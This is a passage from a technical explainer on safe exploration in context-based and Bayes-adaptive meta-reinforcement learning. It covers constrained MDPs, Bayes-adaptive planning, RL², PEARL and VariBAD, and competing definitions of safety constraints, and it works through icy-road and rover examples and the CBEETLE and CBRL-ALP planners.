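# Safe exploration while inferring the task in context-based and Bayes-adaptive meta-reinforcement learning

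## Constraints, beliefs and agents that infer their task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Its errors can do real damage when it controls a robot or sets drug doses. Researchers in safe exploration study how an agent can learn what it needs to while keeping that damage within bounds.

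An agent that has trained on many related environments may already have learned which kinds exist and how to behave well in each. When it enters a new environment, it can infer which kind it is in only from its own experience there. If the environments differ in what is dangerous, the action that would identify the environment may be the one the agent should avoid.

Stating the safe exploration problem exactly requires constrained Markov decision processes to define how much damage is too much, and Bayesian reinforcement learning to represent the agent's uncertainty about which task it faces.

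### Reward, cost and a price on cost

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an environment. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, $J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)]$.

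A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a cost signal $c(s,a)$ beside the reward, and a limit $d$ on its expected total. With $J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)]$, the problem is to find the highest expected reward among the policies whose expected cost stays within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi \,:\, J_c(\pi) \le d} \; J_r(\pi).$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the constrained MDP framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and calls it the prevalent one in the field. The definition has hardly changed since, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one, including the symbol $d$.

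The constraint limits the average cost per episode. If the cost is 1 for each collision and the limit is 1, a policy that has no collisions in ninety-nine episodes and a hundred in the next one satisfies it. This is the wrong requirement for some equipment. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot joint that excessive torque can ruin in a single time step, and they describe a stricter constraint for such cases that must hold at every time step. Learning under the stricter constraint is harder, and engineers often enforce it with an external filter on the agent's actions.

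The standard way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit into a price. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ weighs the excess cost against the reward:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm repeatedly improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the policy's cost $J_c(\pi)$, and updates $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \alpha (J_c(\pi) - d))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. This raises $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the cost is below $d$.

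A delivery robot can take one of two corridors. The short corridor is full of people and gives a reward of 10 with an expected cost of 4, while the back corridor gives a reward of 6 with no cost. If the limit on expected cost is 1, the best policy takes the short corridor one time in four, for an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 7. The best policy in a CMDP may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. With a multiplier of $\lambda = 1$, both corridors are worth 6 after the penalty. The short corridor has the higher penalised reward when $\lambda$ is lower, and the back corridor does when $\lambda$ is higher. The Lagrangian at $\lambda = 1$ equals $6 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, the same as the constrained optimum. This equality is called strong duality, and Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable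 conditions, the corresponding pair of linear programs has no duality gap.

The example also shows a weakness of Lagrangian training. Unless the Lagrange multiplier is exactly 1, the best response is to use one corridor all the time, and whenever the multiplier falls below 1, the robot uses four times its limit. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that policies can violate the constraint during training, and also lists numerical instability and the lack of a general guarantee on convergence speed among the method's known problems. Any assurance the method gives applies only to the final policy.

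### Learning across a family of tasks

The violations would matter less if they happened somewhere harmless, and meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) offers a way to arrange this. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout and appliances, and a robot that started learning from scratch in a customer's home would waste months and might seriously damage the home. Meta-RL first trains the robot in many kitchens, in simulation or under supervision, so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes.

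Each kitchen is a task, meaning one environment from a family, with its own dynamics, rewards or costs. The task stays fixed during an episode, and the agent does not know which one it is. Meta-training samples many tasks from a distribution $p(M)$ and trains the agent to adapt to them. Meta-testing then places the agent in a new task. The context is all the transitions, rewards and any costs the agent has observed so far in the current task.

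Some methods adapt by gradient steps. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), for instance, meta-trains a set of starting weights, collects episodes in the new task and then updates the weights on that data. Context-based methods instead keep the weights fixed, infer from the context which task the agent is probably in, and condition the policy on that inference.

How the agent explores also depends on which rewards count during meta-training. Many benchmarks allow a few free episodes in a new task before they start counting reward. Beck and colleagues observe that this encourages risk-taking, since a bad outcome in a free episode doesn't lower the agent's score. When the danger is physical, an early collision is as harmful as a later one, so safe exploration has to be treated as a problem in which everything counts from the first step.

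### The belief, and the process built on it

The belief is the probability distribution over tasks given the context, $b_t(M) = p(M \mid \text{context})$. Before any context it equals the prior $p(M)$. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write Bayes' rule for it as

$$b_t(M) \;\propto\; p(M)\,p(s_0|M)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P_M(s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i)\,R_M(r_i|s_i,a_i,s_{i+1}),$$

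where $P_M$ and $R_M$ are the transition and reward probabilities in task $M$. Each step multiplies in one factor, which is larger for the tasks that made the observation likely. The policy does not appear in the formula. The agent chose its actions without knowing the task, so the choices themselves carry no evidence about it, and only their results do.

Suppose that the short corridor is clear nine trips in ten in 80% of buildings, but only four trips in ten in the 20% that are congested. The robot enters a new building, tries the corridor and finds it blocked. The congested task gets weight $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ and the uncongested task gets $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, so the robot's belief that the building is congested rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the corridor had been clear, that belief would have fallen to 0.1.

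Humplik and colleagues also show that the current state and the belief together are all that an optimal agent needs from its past. One can therefore treat the pair $(s,b)$ as the state of a new, larger decision process. This is the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), which Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, made the subject of a doctoral thesis. The pair is the information state; Duff and many later authors call it a hyperstate. Leaving aside what the reward reveals, its transition kernel is

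$$P^+(s',b'\,|\,s,b,a) = \Big[\sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s'|s,a)\Big]\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[b' = \mathrm{Bayes}(b,s,a,s')\big].$$

The first part averages the next physical state over all the tasks the agent still considers possible. The second part is deterministic because Bayes' rule fixes the new belief once the new state is known. When the robot enters the corridor at belief 0.2, it moves to "blocked, belief 0.6" with probability 0.2 and to "clear, belief 0.1" with probability 0.8. With finitely many states and a Dirichlet prior, the belief reduces to a table of counts. The probability of moving to $s'$ is then the number of times $s'$ has followed $(s,a)$, including the prior's pseudo-counts, divided by the total for $(s,a)$, and each update adds one to a single entry, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out.

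Nothing in this process is unknown any more. The uncertainty has moved into the state, and an ordinary Bellman equation gives the best achievable value:

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b') \Big].$$

A policy that attains it is Bayes-optimal. The equation has no separate bonus for curiosity. Information enters only through $V^*(s',b')$, as the extra reward that a better belief will earn later. In a simpler version of the corridor example, the short corridor is equally likely to be permanently open, so that a trip earns 10, or permanently blocked, so that a trip earns 0. The back corridor still earns 6, and there is no discounting. With one delivery left, trying the short corridor earns 5 on average, so the Bayes-optimal robot goes round the back. With two deliveries left, trying it earns an average of 5 on the first trip and 8 on the second (10 if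 it turned out open, 6 if not). The total is 13, compared with 12 for using the back corridor twice, so the robot tries the short one. Its initial belief is the same in both cases, but exploring is justified here because the robot can use what it learns on the second delivery.

For most problems, nobody can solve the BAMDP. Duff noted in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that the number of information states grows exponentially with the planning horizon, reaching $|S|^t$ after $t$ steps, which is ten billion for ten states and ten steps. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) identify three obstacles in *VariBAD*. The designer usually does not know how to parameterise the possible transition and reward functions, computing the posterior is often intractable, and planning over beliefs is typically intractable even with the correct posterior. Planners that add a cost budget to the BAMDP face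 all of these problems too.

### RL², PEARL and VariBAD

Meta-RL can replace planning with a neural network trained across many sampled tasks, which learns both to infer the task and to act. Three methods do this, and they differ in the inputs they give the policy. All three maximise reward without constraints.

The belief is a function of the full history, so a network that can remember the history has, in principle, all the information it needs to infer the task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers (its hidden state) from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the new state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task, and the training procedure resets it when the task changes. A standard reinforcement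 learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise reward over the whole series of episodes. Since different tasks need different behaviour, the network can score well only if its hidden state comes to hold something like a belief. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), from the same month, reached the same idea independently.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several levers with unknown chances of paying out. With five levers and ten pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 6.7. The Gittins index, a Bayes-optimal rule for the endless discounted version of the problem, scored 6.6, and posterior sampling scored 5.7. With fifty levers and five hundred pulls, RL² scored 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning that set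 the weights rather than from the network's memory. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, place RL² at the head of the line of memory-based methods that leads to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Its drawback for safety is that any belief about the task is stored in the hidden state in no readable form.

PEARL makes the belief explicit, then acts on a single draw from it. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, describe each task by a short vector $z$, a latent variable that the network learns to use and that no one labels by hand. An encoder turns each transition $c_n = (s_n,a_n,r_n,s'_n)$ in the context into a Gaussian distribution over $z$ and multiplies the results:

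$$q(z|c_{1:N}) \;\propto\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\,\mu(c_n),\,\sigma(c_n)\big).$$

This product of factors, like the one in Bayes' rule, does not depend on the order of the observations, and each further factor narrows the distribution. In a new task, the agent starts with an empty context, so it draws $z$ from the prior, a standard Gaussian, and follows the policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ for a whole episode as though that $z$ were correct. It then adds the episode to the context, recomputes the distribution, draws a new $z$ and repeats. This is a learned form of posterior sampling, an older idea from Bayesian reinforcement learning.

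Learning to act well in one assumed task is far easier than learning to act well under uncertainty, and holding $z$ fixed for an episode makes the agent pursue one hypothesis to its end instead of dithering. On six simulated locomotion problems, Rakelly and colleagues needed 20 to 100 times less meta-training data than earlier methods. When they replaced the distribution with a single best guess, the agent failed to find the goal in a navigation problem with rare rewards. But the main scores count only the episodes after the first two. During the first episode, the agent behaves as if a task drawn at random from the prior were the real one.

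VariBAD gives the policy the whole belief. Its encoder is a recurrent network that reads the context and outputs a Gaussian over a latent variable $m$ at every step. A second network, the decoder, must predict the transitions and rewards of the entire episode from $m$, including those that have not happened yet, and this forces $m$ to carry whatever distinguishes one task from another. The training objective for the encoder at step $t$ is

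$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m|\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H}|m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m|\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m|\tau_{:t-1})\big),$$

where $\tau_{:t}$ is the context up to step $t$ and $\tau_{:H}$ the full trajectory. The first term rewards good predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving the belief further from its previous value than the new evidence warrants. The policy then receives the physical state together with the mean and variance of the latent distribution, as the formulation in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes explicit. That is an approximate information state, and the agent updates it at every step. The decoder plays no part after meta-training. A critic can take the same input, which is how some constrained methods estimate future cost.

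Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two ways of using a belief in a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, where the agent returns to its starting corner every fifteen steps. A Bayes-optimal agent sweeps the cells that could still hold the goal, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling needed six episodes to do as well, because it picks one possible cell, walks straight there, then picks another, often crossing the same ground again. VariBAD reached the optimum by the third episode. On simulated locomotion, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to perform well from the third. The comparison is a little unfair to PEARL, which was not designed to maximise return in a single episode, but the first episode is the one that matters when mistakes do harm.

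Acting on one sampled task instead of the whole belief can make an agent miss useful information as well as slow it down. Suppose the robot has one delivery left, the corridor is either open or blocked for good, and a noticeboard in the lobby shows which. Reading the board reduces the reward by 1. A robot that reads it and then chooses its route earns $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 6 - 1 = 7$ on average, more than the 6 it gets by going round the back. A robot that uses posterior sampling never reads the board, because it plans as if it knew whether the corridor was open, and the board is useful only to an agent that takes account of its uncertainty. It goes straight in half the time and averages 5.5. Posterior sampling can ignore danger for the same reason. If an action is harmless in the sampled task, the agent takes it, whatever probability the rest of the belief gives to harm.

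Humplik and colleagues found a hint of this in practice. In early experiments that they did not report in detail, policies given samples from a learned posterior did worse than policies given a representation of the belief itself. Conditioning on the belief does not make an agent safe, however. A VariBAD agent accounts for every possible task, but only in terms of reward, so it will risk damage that the reward does not reflect.

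### What may differ from task to task

In the experiments with RL², PEARL and VariBAD, the tasks differ in their rewards, their dynamics or both. If a cost signal is added, it can also differ between tasks. How much of the agent's uncertainty concerns safety depends on which of the three vary.

If only the reward varies, say because the parcel goes to a different room in the same building, the agent can learn the cost function during meta-training. It then knows where hazards such as the stairs are, even before it has inferred which room to go to. An ordinary CMDP constraint covers this case fairly well.

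If the dynamics vary between tasks, the danger can differ even when the cost function is the same. Hitting a wall has a cost of 1 in every task, but a braking distance that is ample for a robot on carpet is too short on wet tile. The agent may still learn something about the floor from harmless movements, because the transitions provide evidence about the floor wherever it affects how the robot moves.

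The cost function can also vary. For example, two buildings may have identical corridors and rewards, but in one of them the short corridor runs past a laboratory that robots must not disturb. Bayes' rule as written above cannot distinguish these tasks, since every factor in it takes the same value for both. It needs a further factor at each step, $C_M(c_i|s_i,a_i)$, for the probability of the observed cost in task $M$. The encoders also need the cost as an input. PEARL's encoder takes in $(s,a,r,s')$, and no amount of such data will distinguish the two buildings unless $c$ is included.

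## Why finding out the task can break the constraint, in a worked example

A car has to drive for ten steps on a road that is icy with probability 0.2 and dry otherwise. The surface stays the same throughout the drive, but the car doesn't know at the start which it is. At each step the car can do one of three things. Driving fast earns a reward of 2, but on ice the car skids every time. Driving slowly earns 1, and the car never skids. A brake test takes one step, earns nothing and reveals the surface, but on ice it causes a skid with probability 0.25. Each skid has a cost of 1.

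The icy road and the dry road are two tasks with the same rewards but different costs, and the car starts with a belief of 0.2 that the road is icy. A fast step reveals the surface as surely as the brake test does, since the car either skids or doesn't. Driving slowly reveals nothing about the surface, so a car that only drives slowly still has a belief of 0.2 at the end of the trip.

| Policy | Expected reward | Average skids | Skids on ice |
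|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, then fast if dry and slow if icy | 16.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fast first, then slow after a skid | 18.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sample a surface from the prior and hold it | 18 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Always fast | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Testing first earns 18 on a dry road (nothing for the test, then nine fast steps) and 9 on ice, for an average of $0.8 \times 18 + 0.2 \times 9 = 16.2$. Driving fast first earns 2 more on either surface, but on ice it always causes a skid, while testing first has a one-in-four chance of causing one. Under both policies, the car skids only while it is finding out what the road is like.

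The sampling policy is the one Rakelly and colleagues use in PEARL for the first episode. With probability 0.8 the car assumes a dry road and drives fast for all ten steps, skidding each time if the road is icy. It earns slightly less than the fast-first policy and skids eight times as often, because it keeps driving fast after the first skid. An agent that maximises reward alone skids even more often. Ice doesn't reduce its reward, so it gains nothing by finding out whether the road is icy, and it drives fast for the whole episode.

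If the surface were known in advance, the car could earn 18 on average without skidding. But the only action with no risk is also the only one that gives no information about the surface.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Which of these policies is the best safe one depends on what the word means. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some of which limit an expected cost and others the probability of a violation. When the task is unknown, the designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average over tasks or to each task separately. With a limit of 0.1, four readings give four different answers:

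| Requirement | Best policy | Expected reward | Skids on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 skids, averaged over tasks | Fast first (1/3) or test first (2/3) | 16.87 | 0.5 |
| At most 0.1 expected skids in each task | Test first (40%) or always slow (60%) | 12.48 | 0.1 |
| At least a 90% chance of no skid, checked before each action | Test first | 16.2 | 0.25 |
| No skids ever | Always slow | 10 | 0 |

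The averaged limit is the ordinary CMDP constraint, with the expectation taken over both the prior and chance events within the drive. Testing first uses only half of this limit. The car can use the rest by driving fast first with probability $w$, where $0.05 + 0.15w = 0.1$, so $w = 1/3$. It draws one of the two policies before it sets off and keeps to it throughout the drive. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this a mixture policy. The mixture meets the averaged limit exactly, but its expected number of skids on ice is five times that limit.

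Averaging is popular partly because it is tractable. *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart) limits expected cost mainly because this makes the optimisation easier, and mentions alternative limits that hold with probability one or some other fixed probability. Some theoretical guarantees also average over tasks. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding, Sel and colleagues, 2024) bounds the average constraint violation over the tasks the learner meets, which doesn't rule out a bad result in one of them.

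Under Ni and Kamgarpour's stricter definition, an algorithm explores safely only if every policy it tries in the new task satisfies the constraint in that task. For the car, this means at most 0.1 expected skids on ice. The test causes 0.25, so the car may use it on only 40% of drives and must otherwise go slowly. The expected reward is $0.4 \times 16.2 + 0.6 \times 10 = 12.48$. Most of the loss falls on dry roads, where the car never skids. It earns 13.2 there instead of 20, because it can't drive differently on dry and icy roads until it can tell them apart. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes, is one compromise between the two limits.

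A probabilistic limit sets a minimum chance that the car finishes without any skid. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, prefer this to an expected-cost limit, which they consider ill-suited to many real applications because it lets an agent violate the safety requirement in particular states. Their method estimates the chance that an action taken at the current information state will never lead to a violation, and overrides the action if that chance is too low. If the belief in ice is 0.2, a fast step leaves a 0.8 chance of no skid and fails a 90% check. The brake test leaves a chance of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.95$ and passes, provided that the car then drives slowly on ice. If the belief in ice were above 0.4, the brake test would also fail the check, and the car would drive slowly for the whole trip.

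The 90% is still an average over the belief. On an icy road, the car that tests first has only a 75% chance of avoiding a skid.

It also matters that the check happens before each action. Suppose the constraint instead limits the probability of at least one skid over the whole drive. That probability is 0.2 whether the car drives fast first or drives fast throughout, although on ice the first plan leads to one skid and the second to ten. Skids after the first don't count towards this limit. When the car repeats the check at every step, a skid raises its belief in ice to 1, and any further fast step fails the check. A limit on the expected number of skids also avoids the problem, because it counts every skid. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of violations is always at least as large as the probability of any violation, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability,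 but not the other way round.

If the car must never skid, it can't use the brake test. It drives slowly on every road and never learns that four roads in five are dry, though its safety record looks perfect. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, for a program that plans air strikes and can always choose to stand down. Standing down satisfies every limit but "reveals nothing", and you can't tell from the violation record alone whether a learner failed to find an acceptable plan or had none to find. They also calculate that showing with 95% confidence that a plan goes wrong at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation (since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05). A learner that avoids the plan will never run those trials.

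### How much an average can hide

The gap between the averaged limit and what happens on ice follows a general rule. Let $p(z)$ be the prior probability of task $z$, and let $J_c^z(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in that task. The averaged constraint is

$$\sum_z p(z)\,J_c^z(\pi) \le d.$$

If costs are never negative, no single term of the sum can exceed the total, so $p(z)\,J_c^z(\pi) \le d$ and therefore

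$$J_c^z(\pi) \le \frac{d}{p(z)}.$$

A policy reaches this bound if it uses the whole budget in one task and has no cost in the others. The car's policy does this because only icy roads cause skids, which gives $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. The bound can fail if costs can be negative, because a negative cost in one task can offset extra harm in another.

The bound gets looser as the dangerous task gets rarer. If only one road in a hundred is icy, the bound is $0.1/0.01 = 10$ skids, as many as the car can have in ten steps. Driving fast throughout then satisfies the limit and earns the maximum reward of 20, so it is the best policy. An averaged limit protects least against rare dangers, which the agent has also seen least often in meta-training.

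A designer could try to protect each task by lowering the averaged limit to $d$ times the probability of the rarest task. For the original road, this limit is 0.02, which gives the same mixture as the per-task limit. With many tasks, the limit becomes very small. If the tasks vary continuously, for example in friction, each exact value has probability zero, and no positive averaged limit protects every task. The calculation also depends on the prior being correct.

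Bagci and colleagues give an example where the bound appears without any hidden task. A planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and tolerates violations in 5% of decisions. A cautious plan that never causes a violation in A but causes one in 10% of decisions in B meets this limit on average, and its violation rate in B equals the bound, $0.05/0.5$. In their experiments, which used five scenarios in a wargame simulator, a learner could meet its averaged budget and still break a limit almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. The learner could see which situation it was in, whereas an agent that has to discover its task faces the same averaging and also risks violations while finding out.

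### Constraints set at the start and constraints imposed afresh

On the road with a 1% chance of ice, the car sets off fast and immediately skids, which reveals that the road is icy. The policy that was optimal at the start still has the car drive fast for the nine remaining steps, so it skids nine more times. Reapplying the limit of 0.1 at this point would rule that policy out. The policy still meets the original limit, which applies to the average over icy and dry drives, because icy drives are rare enough for the dry ones to offset them.

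This is known as time inconsistency, and it doesn't occur in ordinary MDPs, where Bellman's principle of optimality guarantees that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a limit on expected costs can break the principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out the example. A process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 1/2, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state with two actions, and the higher-reward action leads to 10%. That action is within the limit when judged from that state alone, but it breaks the limit when judged from the start, because 20% and 10% average to 15%. The agent therefore has to reject the action,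 even though it already knows that it has avoided the 20% region.

Chong and colleagues add a lottery example in which the error is in the opposite direction, as it is on the icy road. A person wants to limit the average risk of going broke before retirement. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal policy for a winner is to squander the money, because a win is too rare to affect the average risk much.

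To restore consistency, Haviv requires the limit to hold with probability one, but this can be too strict. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy then satisfies the constraint in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs exceed the limit whatever the agent does. On the icy road, a limit below one skid would require the agent to drive slowly for ever.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem for agents that act on a belief. In its example, a rover can take a tunnel that is rocky with probability 0.5. Rocks cost 10, the limit on expected cost is 5, and a sensor reports correctly 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the rover's belief that the tunnel is rocky rises to 0.8 and the tunnel's expected cost rises to 8, but the rover may still enter under the optimal policy. Ho and colleagues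 call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Solving the problem again after each observation can prevent these violations, but it can also lower the reward. In a simplified version of the rover problem, a standard solver earned an average reward of 12 but broke the limit, as Ho and colleagues measured it, in 51% of runs. Solving again at every step removed the violations but cut the reward to about 6. The first action had been chosen as part of a plan that took later risks, and the new plans avoided those risks. Ho and colleagues' own algorithm earned 10 with no violations, because it planned from the start to satisfy the constraint at every later belief. In some of their larger problems, solving again at every step did not remove the violations.

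Their rule adds up the expected cost of the actions taken so far, each calculated from the agent's belief when it acted, and requires this sum plus the expected future cost to stay within the limit, which is 0.1 here. With a 1% chance of ice, the first fast step adds 0.01 to the sum. After a skid, another fast step would add 1, so the car must slow down. Its expected reward falls only from 20 to 19.91, while the number of skids on an icy road falls from ten to one. That one skid still has a cost of 1, ten times the limit, but the rule allows it because it counts only the 0.01 expected before the step.

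## Keeping expected cost within a budget, averaged over the belief

An averaged limit can permit harm that nobody would accept once the task is known. Many planners still use one because the designer only has to state how much cost the agent may incur on average. Solving a BAMDP already accounts for the later reward that information will bring. With a cost signal added, the same optimisation also determines how much risk that information is worth, so the agent needs no separate rule for when and how to explore.

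Suppose the limit on expected skids for the car on the possibly icy road starts at zero and rises. The best use of the first 0.05 expected skids is the brake test, which raises the expected reward from 10 to 16.2, or 124 units of reward per skid. Once the car tests the road on every drive, the next best use is to replace the test with a fast step. This adds 2 to the expected reward and 0.15 to the expected skids, or about 13 units per skid. Above 0.2 expected skids, a higher limit only lets the car drive fast on roads it knows are icy, which earns 1 unit per skid. These rates are the optimal values of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ at each limit.

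### A linear program over information states

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, write the whole problem as a linear program. Its variables $y(s,b,a)$ are occupancy measures: the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in information state $(s,b)$. With $P^+$ as the transition kernel of the BAMDP and $d$ as the cost limit, the program is

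$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{y \ge 0}\;& \sum_{s,b,a} R(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\\
\text{subject to}\;& \sum_{a'} y(s',b',a') = \mathbf{1}\big[(s',b')=(s_0,b_0)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s,b,a} P^+(s',b'|s,b,a)\,y(s,b,a) \;\;\text{for all } (s',b'),\\
& \sum_{s,b,a} C(s,a)\,y(s,b,a) \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

The equality ensures that the agent acts in each information state as often as it arrives there, and the last line keeps expected cost within the budget. The problem is a linear program because total reward and total cost are linear in $y$, although they depend on the policy in a complicated way. Normalizing the solution over actions gives the policy $\pi(a|s,b) = y(s,b,a)/\sum_{a'} y(s,b,a')$.

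For the car with a limit of 0.1, the solution is the mixture found earlier, with $y = 1/3$ for a fast step and $y = 2/3$ for the brake test in the first information state. In every later information state the car has one best action. This is typical, because with $K$ cost limits some optimal policy randomises at most $K$ times, and here $K = 1$. The prior enters the program as the starting point $b_0$, and a policy that is optimal for one prior may break the limit under another.

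Solving the program exactly is as hard as solving the BAMDP itself, because an agent that runs indefinitely can reach infinitely many information states. Approximate planners differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### CBEETLE: carrying the remaining budget in the state

Kim and colleagues built CBEETLE in 2012 by adding a cost limit to BEETLE, an earlier Bayesian planner. The agent knows the reward and cost functions but not the transition probabilities, and its belief is a product of Dirichlet distributions, one for each pair of state and action. To this information state CBEETLE adds one more number, the admissible cost $d_t$, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur without breaking the limit. It starts at $d_0 = d$ and changes by

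$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Subtracting the cost just incurred gives the remaining budget. Dividing by $\gamma$ restates it in the units of the next step, because later costs are discounted. With a budget of 25 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that costs 1 leaves about 24.2, and an action that costs nothing leaves about 25.3. An agent can therefore rebuild its budget by taking actions that cost nothing. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds a remaining budget to the state and divides it by $\gamma$, but in an ordinary CMDP.

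CBEETLE stores each candidate plan as a pair of functions of the unknown transition probabilities $\theta$. One function, $\alpha_R(\theta)$, gives the plan's expected reward if $\theta$ is the truth, and the other, $\alpha_C(\theta)$, gives its expected cost. Averaging them over the belief gives $\alpha_R(b)$ and $\alpha_C(b)$. The agent then chooses the probability $w_i$ of following each plan $i$ by solving a small linear program:

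$$\max_{w \ge 0} \sum_i w_i\,\alpha_{i,R}(b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\,\alpha_{i,C}(b) \le d_t, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

As with the delivery robot's two corridors, the best choice often mixes two plans to bring the expected cost to exactly $d_t$, so the best policy may have to randomise.

During planning, CBEETLE must also divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. An earlier method divided it in proportion to their probabilities, while CBEETLE chooses the division that earns the most reward. Suppose the car has a limit of 0.1 and uses the brake test, which leaves 0.05. A proportional division allows 0.05 expected skids on either surface, but the car can't skid on a dry road, so the dry-road share goes unused. Moving the whole allowance to icy roads permits 0.25 expected skids there. This earns slightly more reward by concentrating the permitted harm in the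 dangerous task.

The exact reward and cost functions are polynomials whose number of terms grows exponentially as planning proceeds. CBEETLE approximates them with a fixed set of simpler functions and plans only at a sample of beliefs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can cause the resulting policy to violate the cost limit.

One test of CBEETLE uses a chain of five states. Action 1 costs 1, and earns 10 in the fifth state. Action 2 is free and earns 2 anywhere. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and makes the other action's transition. The agent knows everything except this slip probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. At limits of 75, 50 and 25, the average cost over 200 trials was 75.05, 49.96 and 25.12, and the average reward was 287.70, 264.97 and 212.19, compared with 354.68 without an effective limit. Computing the policy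 took 2.4 minutes at the loosest limit and 81 minutes at the tightest, because a binding limit makes the planner keep two plans instead of one at more of its beliefs.

In a second test, a battery-powered robot collects flags in a maze of 33 cells. Every action has a cost of 1 except waiting at the charging station. When Kim and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 20, which has no effect, to 18, the robot began to wait at the station between flags, and often before the first one, when it was most uncertain about how it moved. It did this without being instructed to be careful while uncertain. The reward fell only from 1.02 to 0.93, but planning took more than twelve hours.

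### CBRL-ALP: planning with a finite set of beliefs

CBRL-ALP, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves the large linear program directly, using a finite set $\hat B$ of sampled beliefs. After an observation, the exact new belief is usually not in the set. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier planner for problems with a hidden state, which also uses a finite set and writes any other belief as a weighted average of the set's members. This method is hard to apply to beliefs about transition probabilities, because there is no straightforward way to write an arbitrary Dirichlet distribution as an average of a few others.

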